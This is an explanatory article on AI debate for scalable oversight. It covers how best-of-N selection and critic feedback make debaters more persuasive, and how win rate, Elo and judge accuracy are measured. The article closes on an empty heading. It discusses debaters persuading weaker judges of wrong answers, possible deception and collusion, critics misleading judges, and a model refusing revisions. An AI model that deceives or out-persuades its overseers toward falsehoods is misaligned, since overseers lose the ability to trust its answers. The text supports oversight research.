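# Training persuasive AI debaters: choosing among several arguments and revising them on feedback

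## What an AI debate is and how persuasiveness is measured

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check. Two language models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers. A judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. Developers can make the debaters win more often by training them or by selecting among their arguments. Debate is part of scalable oversight, which is research on ways to supervise AI that still work once the systems know more than the people in charge of them.

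Training a language model usually depends on someone telling good outputs from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) grades tasks by how hard that is. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and the model imitates the demonstration. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform but still easy to judge. For example, someone who could never steer an oddly built robot through a backflip can see whether it landed one. For still harder tasks, people can't judge the answer either, because it is difficult to follow or has a flaw too subtle to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might a criticism of that criticism. In a debate, models exchange these criticisms in front of a judge until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to decide.

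### The original proposal

In an AI debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss. A model learns to play through self-play, debating a copy of itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, nobody has to run the debate, since the model's opening answer is what the user wanted.

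Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one branch of it. If both players are strong, the branch they pick is evidence about the whole tree, just as an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game.

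An analogy with complexity theory makes the idea more exact. Let the judge be an algorithm H whose running time stays manageable (polynomial) as questions grow. In a two-step debate about a claim q, Alice wins if she can find a statement x such that H still accepts the claim whatever reply y Bob makes:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further step adds another quantifier. A judge who checks a single answer with its supporting evidence can settle the problems in the class NP. With perfect players and a polynomial number of steps, a judge of the same ability can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a huge number. She states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and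 Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

Real debaters are not perfect players, so the proposal rests on an assumption that Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, they hoped, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can in the game's Nash equilibria (states in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone). Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later supported part of this with a theorem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. If a problem has a formal debate protocol of the kind they define, the player with the correct answer can secure the larger expected payoff even with limited computing time. The theorem is about mechanical verifiers, and it leaves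 open whether a person reading prose behaves enough like one for the result to apply.

The 2018 evidence came from a game played with pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole picture, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One player named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, which they could choose but not fake. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest player won 88.9% of the time when the players chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these games, the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. When the liar could instead win through any mistake by the judge, the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The results are encouraging for the debate format, but the players were search algorithms with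 full access to the judge, and sentences can mislead in ways that pixels cannot.

Irving and colleagues themselves warned that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and that a much stronger debater may tell lies its opponent cannot refute. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) also questioned whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

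### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In 2018, few models were more capable than their judges at anything expressible in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues suggested simulating that gap by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this information asymmetry in the set-up that most work on persuasive debaters now follows.

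The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues used its science-fiction stories, which have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They kept questions that all readers with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of readers with 45 seconds did. They also cut the four answers to each question down to two, the correct one and the "best distractor", which is the wrong answer that readers found most tempting. Both debaters can read the story. The judge sees the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters write.

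A debate lasts three rounds. In each round the debaters write simultaneously, so they can respond only to arguments from earlier rounds. They are told to set out a case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and rebut in the third. Each may use a private scratchpad before writing. Each argument is limited to 150 words, so the full transcript has at most 900. Debaters can quote the story, and a simple program checks every quotation against the text, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and marks it as verified or unverified. Without this check, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is true. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) keeps most of this design but shortens the debate to two rounds.

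In the QuALITY debates, the experimenters assign the answers, and one debater always has the wrong one. This is a large departure from the original game, in which Irving and colleagues let the players choose their answers. Both could choose the same one, so nobody had to defend a falsehood. The digit game also used assigned answers, for a reason that applies to the QuALITY debates too. If the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and a model that learned to play well would adopt it. Assigning answers also gives experimenters dishonest arguments to test the judge with.

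Researchers test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and nobody argues back. The consultant defends the correct answer half the time. In Khan and colleagues' version, the judge could question the consultant between rounds, and the consultant had 300 words per argument so that the judge got as much text as in a debate. Arnesen and colleagues dropped the questioning and added two stronger comparisons. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer. Double consultancy shows the judge both sets of speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy must therefore come from the debaters' exposure to each other, in training or in the debate itself.

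Debates can be self-play, between two copies of one model, or cross-play, between different models or between copies of one model with different amounts of optimisation behind their arguments. Experimenters use cross-play to find out which debater is more persuasive, and self-play to measure how well the judge does when the debaters are equally skilled.

### A proposer and an opposing critic

Many tasks do not come with two candidate answers, so researchers have one player, the proposer, offer a solution and another, the critic, argue to the judge that it is wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model this way on mathematics problems. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the training reward.) A weaker judge model reads the solution and the critique,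 then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is the fraction of votes it wins, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. If the proposer wins six of the eight votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A longer version lets the proposer reply before the vote.

A QuALITY debater is assigned its answer, so it can improve its chances only by arguing better. A proposer writes its own solution, so it can win either by producing a good one or by persuading the judge of a bad one, and training may push it either way. This format therefore makes it possible to measure how often the proposer's own solutions are correct, which a debate with assigned answers does not. The critic is always rewarded for the judge rejecting the solution, so whenever the proposer is right, the critic gets more reward by misleading the judge than by agreeing.

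### Win rate, Elo rating and judge accuracy

Persuasiveness is how often a judge sides with a debater. For debates with assigned answers, Khan and colleagues measured it by win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they ran every question twice, with the debaters swapping answers, and averaged the two win rates. For example, a debater that wins 70% of its debates under one assignment and 40% under the other has a win rate of 55%. It counts as the more persuasive of the two debaters because its win rate is above 50%.

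A win rate describes one pairing. To place many debaters on one scale, researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess, which gives each player a number E and predicts the result of a match from the difference:

probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Khan and colleagues set the rating of Claude 2.1, a 2023 Anthropic model, to zero when it wrote one argument per turn. Their strongest set-up in the tests with human judges, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 sampled arguments, was rated 141. The formula gives 1/(1 + 10^((0 − 141)/400)), or about 0.69, so it predicts that the debater rated 141 will beat the one rated 0 about 69% of the time. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so ratings of 241 and 100 would give the same prediction.

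The ratings came from a tournament of 20 debaters. Each debater met four opponents of similar standing, which took 40 matches instead of the 190 needed to play every pairing. Each match was played under both assignments, giving 80 win rates. An optimisation routine then searched for the ratings that best predicted these win rates. A rating holds for the judges who produced it and may not hold for others. Language-model judges put two of the weaker debaters 139 points apart, but human judges did about equally well with either.

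These measures can be calculated without knowing which answers are correct. When the correct answers are known, researchers can split each debater's rating into two, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect answers. If the first debater defends the correct answer, the same formula uses its correct rating and the second debater's incorrect rating. The difference between a debater's two ratings shows how much easier it is for that debater to argue for the truth.

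Judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, also requires the answer key. Researchers usually measure it in self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself. Both copies have the same correct and incorrect ratings, so the formula predicts accuracy from the gap between those ratings alone. It predicts 50% if there is no gap, 64% if the correct rating is 100 points higher, and 76% if it is 200 points higher. If a debater becomes equally more persuasive on both sides, the predicted accuracy doesn't change. For consultancy, accuracy is the average over consultants arguing for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%.

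Raw accuracy is hard to compare between tasks, and some papers therefore report the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling that a method closes:

(method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The percentage of the gap that debate recovers is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline and the ceiling. Khan and colleagues use a judge with no arguments to read as the baseline and a judge who can read the story as the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues applied the measure to the proposer's solutions. Their model reached 72.6% accuracy when it trained against the judge without a critic, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures.

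Debate is meant to make the judge accurate, but developers optimise win rate instead. The simplest reason is that measuring accuracy requires correct answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them. Khan and colleagues gave another reason, which is that models trained to give answers people approve of are often reluctant to defend a falsehood and sometimes concede when they have the wrong answer. If the wrong side always conceded, the judge would score 100%, but the method would still be useless on a question the debaters themselves could not answer. When Khan and colleagues gave the incorrect debater tips on deception, accuracy rose, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. Win rate averaged over both assignments penalises conceding, since a debater that gives up whenever it has the wrong answer loses all those debates.

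But a win means only that the judge agreed. Irving and colleagues admitted that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because, without a prior definition of honesty, the two could collude on consistent lies. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the judge comes closer to the truth when debaters learn to win more often.

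## Sampling several arguments and keeping the one a judge prefers

A language model that gets the same request twice will usually write two different arguments, because it picks each token partly at random. In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N candidate arguments, a second model called the preference model scores them in place of the judge, and only the highest-scoring one goes into the debate. The method needs no correct answers and doesn't change the debater's weights, so researchers can use it on commercial models they can't train. They often use it as an easier substitute for training a debater to win.

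### How Khan and colleagues selected arguments

In the QuALITY debates, Khan and colleagues repeated the selection for each debater in every round. They made the candidates more varied by raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's writing. The temperature was 0.4 when a debater wrote one argument, 0.8 when it wrote up to 16, and 1.0 when it wrote 32. At a low temperature, many of the candidates might be nearly identical, which would leave little to choose between.

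The prompt set a target of about 100 words. A program rejected drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, because language-model judges tend to favour long arguments. The debater wrote three drafts for every candidate needed (48 when N is 16) so that enough would pass this filter. If too few passed, the program filled the remaining places with rejected drafts, shortening any that were too long. It also removed the debater's private notes and marked each quotation as verified or unverified, so that the preference model received each candidate in the same form as the judge would.

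The preference model then scored each candidate as part of a debate. Because the two debaters write simultaneously, the opponent's argument for that round was not yet available, so Khan and colleagues paired every candidate with the same dummy reply: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." In the second and third rounds, the transcript also included both debaters' actual arguments from earlier rounds.

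The preference model was usually GPT-4-Turbo. Like the judge, it read the question, the two answers and the transcript but not the story. Its instructions were also close to the judge's, but it had to reply with a single token, A or B, instead of reasoning in writing first. A candidate's score was the log probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) that the model gave to the letter the candidate was defending. Khan and colleagues could see log probabilities only for the five most likely tokens. If the letter was not among them, the candidate scored −100, which in practice ruled it out.

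One published example shows two candidate arguments from the same debater. The story's narrator meets a man called Ildwar Gorb, who claims to come from another planet, and the debater has to show that the narrator does not see Gorb as a hero. The first candidate quotes the narrator's suspicion of a swindle and his curt goodbye. The second quotes the narrator admitting that he could appreciate Gorb's cleverness, then claims that he never expresses admiration. Their log probabilities were about −0.00015 and −0.0476, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.9998 and 0.953, so the program kept the first.

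If the preference model had only named a winner, both candidates would have won, and the program would have had no reason to prefer either. But the model also gave probabilities, which put the chance that the candidate's answer was the wrong choice at about 1 in 6,500 for the first candidate and about 1 in 21 for the second. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first debate experiments in 2026, used token probabilities for the same reason, since many candidates may tie at five votes out of five if a judge votes only five times on each.

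The procedure takes many more model calls than an ordinary debate. Two debaters writing for three rounds produce six arguments for the judge to read. With N at 16, the debaters write 288 drafts to produce 96 candidates, and the preference model scores all 96 to choose the six.

### The mathematics of keeping the best

Suppose a debater has written a pool of N arguments, and the preference model has ranked them from 1 (the worst) to N (the best). Someone draws n arguments from the pool at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and keeps the best of those drawn. The probability of keeping the argument with rank r is

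P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that all n draws have rank r or lower. The second is the probability that they all rank below r. The difference is the probability that r is the best rank drawn.

With four arguments and two draws, the worst argument is kept with probability 1/16, since both draws have to land on it. The second-worst is kept with probability 4/16 − 1/16 = 3/16, the second-best with 5/16, and the best with 7/16. Each would have a 4/16 chance without selection, so two draws raise the best argument's chance from 25% to about 44%. Four draws raise it to 68% and eight to 90%.

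Khan and colleagues sampled new candidates for each debater and kept the top one, so they did not need this formula. It is useful for comparing many values of n. Arcadia Alignment generated one pool of 50 solutions per question, scored it once and used the formula to calculate what best-of-2, best-of-5 or best-of-10 would have chosen. This takes less compute than running every version separately, but the estimates become noisier as n rises because they depend on fewer arguments at the top of the pool.

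The benefit of extra samples shrinks quickly. The best of n arguments drawn at random from a very large pool ranks, on average, above n/(n+1) of the pool. Going from one sample to two therefore moves the average choice from the 50th percentile to the 67th, but going from 16 to 32 moves it only from the 94th to the 97th.

Another way to measure the strength of selection is to ask how far the chosen arguments differ from what the model would have written anyway. Let u be the share of the pool that ranks below an argument. Without selection, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Best-of-n makes an argument at position u more likely by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is the average logarithm of this factor over the arguments that selection keeps. Among those arguments, log u averages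 −1/n, so the divergence is

log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ties between scores can only make the divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound.

| Samples (n) | Average percentile of the chosen argument | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 67 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 89 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 97 | 2.50 |

Each doubling of n doubles the number of arguments to write and score but adds at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence from the original model. A debater would need about 106 samples to reach twice the divergence of best-of-16.

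The factor nuⁿ⁻¹ also cannot exceed n, so best-of-n can make any kind of argument at most n times more common. If a model produces a line of attack once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 will select it at most 16 times in 10,000. Training has no such limit because it changes what the model tends to write. Best-of-n is therefore a mild form of optimisation, and a debater that behaves well under it might behave differently after long training.

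### How much more often the debaters won

A high score against a dummy reply is useful only if the argument also wins against a real opponent. Khan and colleagues' tournament included several matches between copies of one model that differed only in the number of candidates. The table gives the win rate, in percent, of the copy with more candidates. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates during the tournament, and two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, judged the same transcripts afterwards.

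| Debater | Candidates | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 against 1 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8 against 4 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 51.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 64.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 59.9 | 58.5 | 54.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 55.6 | 52.4 | 54.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 8 | 54.6 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
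| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 8 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 16 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 50.3 |

Each match covered 291 questions under both assignments, for a total of 582 debates. If those debates were independent, the standard error would be about two percentage points, so the results within a point of 50% are effectively draws.

Selection made the weaker debaters much more persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo selecting from 16 candidates beat its own single arguments 77% of the time, equivalent to a gap of about 214 Elo points. Khan and colleagues reported that GPT-4-Turbo's own persuasiveness as a debater stopped rising after 16 candidates. They suggested that the higher temperature used for 32 may have made the arguments too varied for any further gain. Because the number of candidates and the temperature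 both changed, the comparison cannot show what 32 candidates would have achieved at the earlier temperature of 0.8. But moving from 8 to 16 candidates at that temperature also brought little improvement, so the temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The scores may have been part of the problem, though Khan and colleagues did not test this. GPT-4-Turbo writes competent arguments, and the dummy reply offers no evidence. If several candidates are almost certain to beat it, small differences between their scores may be poor predictors of which would do best in a real debate.

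The choice of model mattered more overall than the number of candidates. The best of 16 arguments from GPT-3.5-Turbo lost to single arguments from Claude 2.1 in 58% of debates judged by GPT-4-Turbo. But selection could sometimes make up for a smaller gap between models. With the same judge, Claude 2.1 with four candidates finished the tournament two places above GPT-4-Turbo with one.

Some of the improvement was specific to the judge. GPT-4-Turbo was the preference model for every debater in the tournament, so the selected arguments were the ones it rated most convincing. Claude 2.1 with 16 candidates came fourth out of 20 when GPT-4-Turbo judged, but seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Khan and colleagues attributed this drop to the mismatch between the preference model and the judge. The smaller win rates in the last column of the table are weaker evidence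 of a mismatch, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was a poor judge, which pulled most win rates towards 50%.

Even so, most of the gains remained when the judge changed, which suggests that selection also favored arguments with more general appeal. One plausible reason is that debaters with best-of-N used more verified quotations on average than the same models without it, as Khan and colleagues found. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations, so arguments with more of them had an advantage.

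### Why selection has more to work with on the wrong side

Picking the best candidate helps only if the candidates differ in quality. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 will on average score about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. When the standard deviation is small, the improvement is small even with many candidates.

Khan and colleagues compared the highest and lowest scores among the 16 candidates in each round and found a larger gap when the debater was defending the incorrect answer. They concluded that there are many poor ways to argue for a wrong answer and that best-of-N discards the unpersuasive ones. A debater with the correct answer can usually find a passage that supports it, so even its average draft may be convincing. Drafts for the wrong answer may vary more, because one might quote a line that helps the opponent while another quotes a suggestive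 but misleading passage.

As a made-up example, suppose the candidate arguments for a correct answer have probabilities of beating the dummy between 0.95 and 0.99, while those for the wrong answer range from 0.3 to 0.9. Selection can add very little to the first group because a probability cannot exceed 1, but it could turn a likely loss into a likely win for the second. This is a concern when selection is used on a single adviser with no opponent, because it could help wrong answers more than correct ones. In a debate, the honest side also chooses its best argument and can attack the misleading one, so the spread of scores alone doesn't show which side gains more, and the judge's accuracy has to be measured separately.

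As a debate went on, GPT-4-Turbo gave lower probabilities to candidate arguments for the incorrect answer and higher ones to those for the correct answer. The false case apparently became harder to make once the transcript contained real arguments from the other side. This pattern may depend on the preference model. GPT-4-Base, which had no chat training, consistently gave the incorrect side lower probabilities, but it also had a strong bias towards one answer position, which may explain part of the difference.

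### Asking a model which argument is most persuasive

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a later Google DeepMind study, adapted the set-up of Khan and colleagues but used a simpler form of selection. The debater, Gemini Pro 1.5, wrote four arguments independently. The same model then picked the most persuasive of the four, without a dummy reply or a numerical score.

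The researchers compared the arguments with one another instead of with a dummy, partly because they had no access to the debater's log probabilities and partly because they thought it more principled. They let the debater model choose instead of the judge because they expected the debater model to evaluate arguments better. Many of their judges were weaker models, such as Gemma7B and GPT-3.5.

Comparing candidates directly avoids the problem of several scoring close to certainty against an empty reply. But it yields only one choice, so researchers can't reuse the results to calculate the effect of a different n. It also selects the argument the debater model rates most persuasive, which may not be the one that would most persuade a weaker judge. Khan and colleagues found that selection raised Elo ratings most when the preference model and the judge were the same model. Kenton and colleagues'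 approach loses some of that advantage when the judge is a different model, but it also gives the debater less opportunity to exploit one judge's quirks.

Their version made Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive, with a higher Elo rating for four candidates than for one, but the judge's accuracy hardly changed. The ratings came from one-round debates, in which both sides made an opening argument and neither could reply. They therefore measure how convincing an opening is next to another opening, not whether it would hold up under criticism. The ratings also can't be compared directly with those of Khan and colleagues, because this study divided rating differences by 500 instead of 400 in the Elo formula.

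### Scoring an argument without a real reply

The main weakness of both methods is that the preference model scores each candidate argument before an opponent has responded to it. In a debate, a strong argument still convinces the judge after the opponent's response. Selecting arguments without that response favors those that look convincing on their own, which are also the kind that help a consultant succeed.

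One debate that Khan and colleagues showed to human judges illustrates the difference. The question was about a girl called Teena and her part in the first two chapters of a story. According to the wrong answer, her neighbour Eddie taught her about isotopes during a hike. The debater defending it quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive, and a reader without the story would have no reason to doubt that he said this on the hike. The opponent replied that the conversation took place later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. A dummy reply could not have mentioned the dinner, so the first argument would have looked well supported beside it, and the preference model had no way to penalise the argument for misplacing the quotation.

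The problem is worst in the opening round, when the transcript contains nothing from the opponent, who still has two rounds to reply. In later rounds, a candidate that ignores an earlier objection can score lower because the objection is in the transcript. In the last round, no replies follow, and the dummy stands in only for the closing argument that the opponent is writing at the same time. But the procedure still chooses each argument for its immediate effect, so an opening gets no credit for leading the opponent into a weak position two rounds later.

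The tournament results show that the dummy is still a usable approximation. Debaters who chose from more candidates usually won against real opponents, until the gains levelled off. An argument that is persuasive on its own tends to be somewhat more persuasive in a debate as well. The results cannot show how many arguments the program discarded that would have held up better against a reply than the higher-scoring ones it kept. To find out, the opponent would have to write actual replies to every candidate, which Arcadia Alignment did in its experiments using much more computation.

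## Revising an argument on a critic's feedback

Best-of-N sampling can choose only among arguments the debater has already written. If all 16 drafts miss the best passage in the story, the argument that reaches the judge will miss it too. In critique-and-refinement, a second model, the feedback critic, comments on a draft, and the debater rewrites the draft to improve it before the judge reads it. The judge never sees the comments. The feedback critic helps the debater, unlike an opposing critic, which argues against the debater in front of the judge.

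### Where the method came from

The idea of having models criticise drafts grew out of attempts to help people check a model's work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to criticise short summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not.

The researchers also trained the models to rewrite a summary in response to a critique. In one example, the task was to describe the setting of a story about a king called Steve, and the first summary placed it in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game, so the rewrite added that the kingdom was in Minecraft. Because some critiques are useless, the models also learned to answer Yes or No when asked whether a critique was valid and helpful. The probabilities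 of the two answers give a score:

helpfulness = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.6 and No a probability of 0.2, the critique scores 0.75. Large models improved their summaries more by sampling several critiques and revising on a good one than by revising without a critique. Small models did not improve either way.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no training. One model writes a draft, then comments on it and rewrites it up to four times, guided only by examples in its prompts. Specific feedback worked best. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

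The gains were large on tasks where people or models rated the output by preference. GPT-4's preference score for replies in a conversation rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. In mathematics, its accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The feedback usually missed the mistakes, and ChatGPT's comment on 94% of its solutions was "everything looks good." The gain grew to 5% or more when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. Revision can therefore make a text much more appealing without making it more correct, which is a concern in debate because the debater tries to win the judge's approval.

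### The steps in a debate

Khan and colleagues combined the two ideas. Each argument goes through one revision, as in a single pass of Self-Refine, but the critic writes several critiques and a preference model chooses between them. For a debater that also uses best-of-4, with eight critiques, the procedure in each round is:

1. The debater writes four drafts, and GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a stand-in for the judge, picks the most persuasive.
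2. The critic reads that draft and writes eight critiques of it.
3. GPT-4-Turbo, now with a different prompt, scores each critique for helpfulness.
4. The debater reads the critique with the highest score and writes four new versions of its argument.
5. GPT-4-Turbo, again standing in for the judge, picks the most persuasive version, which goes into the debate.

A debater without best-of-N writes one draft and one new version, so only the critiques need scoring.

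The critic can read the story and is instructed, above all, to suggest better quotations. It should also point out repeated or unverified quotations and tell the debater not to concede. It knows which answer the debater has to defend and must not give advice that supports the other one.

To score a critique, GPT-4-Turbo reads the debate so far and judges whether the critique is helpful, answering Y or N. The score is the log probability of Y. A critique counts as helpful only if it helps the debater support its assigned answer. GPT-4-Turbo does not see the story at this step, so it cannot check whether a quotation the critic suggests is real or means what the critic says it means.

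The debater benefits from two kinds of feedback, the critic's advice on what to change and the preference model's scores. In the debate about Teena, for example, a critic could advise the debater with the correct answer to quote her mother's question at dinner. The scores only determine which critique the debater reads and which version of the argument the judge reads. Neither kind of feedback depends on whether the debater's answer is correct.

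The procedure also never compares the new versions with the original draft, so if revision makes the argument worse, it still goes to the judge.

A critique affects oversight differently when it goes to the debater instead of the judge. Saunders and colleagues showed critiques to the people checking the work, which helped them find flaws. A feedback critic reports flaws to the debater, who can remove them before the judge sees the argument. The critic's prompt even includes an instruction to have the debater remove any quotation that accidentally supports the other side. Removing such a quotation may spare the judge needless confusion if the debater has the correct answer, but if the debater is wrong, the judge may lose a useful clue unless the opponent finds the same passage.

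### Problems with the revised arguments

In early experiments, debaters wrote much longer arguments after reading a critique. These arguments won more often than the unrevised ones, but Khan and colleagues could not tell whether they were better or only longer. They limited the debater's words and restricted the critic to 150 words and two bullet points. When the critic had made five points, debaters tried to act on all of them and ignored the word limit. Revised arguments still tended to be longer than others under these limits, so length may still have given them a small advantage.

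Revision also made debaters concede more often. A critic could ask the debater assigned the wrong answer for something impossible, such as evidence that the story did not contain. The problem was worst in consultancy, where a minor change to a prompt sometimes affected another 2–3% of the questions. To reduce concessions, the researchers repeated the assigned answer when they asked for the rewrite, told the debater not to concede, and allowed it to ignore suggestions that would weaken its case. They also told the critic to be constructive and, if the story offered no supporting quotations, to help the debater form "a strategic argument without relying on quotes." These instructions kept debaters arguing, even when they had no evidence for their answer.

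Some debaters revealed that they had received help by using phrases such as "The critique suggests". Debaters with the wrong answer did this more often, which could have given the judge a clue unrelated to the argument. The prompt banned such phrases, and a program rejected rewrites that mentioned a critique. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused, for ethical reasons, to revise an argument, and the program then used the original draft.

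Khan and colleagues did not fully solve the problem of critics misquoting the story. They instructed the debater to add the quotations the critic suggested, so a misquotation could end up in the argument. The quotation check should mark it as unverified, but that would give the judge a reason to distrust an argument the advice was meant to strengthen.

### Revision and best-of-N at equal cost

A debater could use the model calls for revision to write more drafts instead. With N drafts, C critiques and N rewrites, each argument takes 2N + C calls. Best-of-4 with eight critiques therefore takes 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 calls, the same as best-of-16. This count leaves out scoring and the spare drafts that debaters write to meet the word limits, but GPT-4-Turbo scores 16 texts either way. Khan and colleagues found best-of-16 more persuasive than best-of-4 with eight critiques.

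The tournament never matched a model's best-of-16 version against the same model's best-of-4 version with eight critiques. But in several other matches, a model that revised its arguments debated a copy that did not. The table shows the revising copy's win rate in percent, with calls per argument in brackets.

| Debater | With revision | Without revision | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
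|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 2 critiques (4) | Single draft (1) | 54.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | 2 critiques (4) | Best-of-4 (4) | 41.3 | 43.1 | 50.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 critiques (18) | Best-of-4 (4) | 43.0 | 45.3 | 52.1 |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 critiques (18) | Best-of-8 (8) | 39.8 | 40.4 | 47.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | Best-of-4, 8 critiques (16) | Best-of-8 (8) | 49.1 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 critiques (18) | Single draft (1) | 50.4 | 50.6 | 54.1 |
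| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 critiques (18) | Best-of-4 (4) | 43.4 | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Best-of-4, 8 critiques (16) | Best-of-8 (8) | 42.7 | 46.4 | 49.8 |

Revision made debaters more persuasive than they were without help. Claude 2.1 with two critiques beat its single drafts under all three judges. GPT-4-Turbo improved much less, needing 18 calls to barely beat a single draft under two of the judges.

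With the same number of calls, a debater usually did better by writing extra drafts than by revising on feedback. Claude 2.1 with two critiques and Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 both used four calls. Best-of-4 won about 59% of their debates when GPT-4-Turbo judged and 57% when Claude 2.1 judged, and the two tied when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 also ranked higher overall than the version that added eight critiques and a rewrite, even though that version used four times as many calls.

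Khan and colleagues suggested that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument. An earlier finding by Saunders and colleagues is consistent with this. They compared how well models could detect that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw, and found no clear trend of explanation catching up with detection as the models grew. Even large models seemed to detect flaws that they did not describe.

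The tournament is weaker evidence for this explanation because a revision can fail for several reasons. The critic may give bad advice, the preference model may choose the wrong critique, or the debater may be unable to fit good advice into an argument of about 100 words. Khan and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately.

With best-of-16, GPT-4-Turbo also chose from 16 finished arguments, so it could match its own preferences as a judge more closely than with best-of-4 and eight critiques, where it chose from four at a time. When GPT-4-Turbo judged, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and eight critiques finished three places behind its best-of-16 version, but it finished ahead under both other judges. Some of best-of-16's lead therefore came from selecting arguments that suited one judge. GPT-4-Turbo's own best-of-16 version stayed ahead of its revising version under every judge, so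 the difficulty of writing critiques explains that model's results better than Claude 2.1's.

### Training critics to give better feedback

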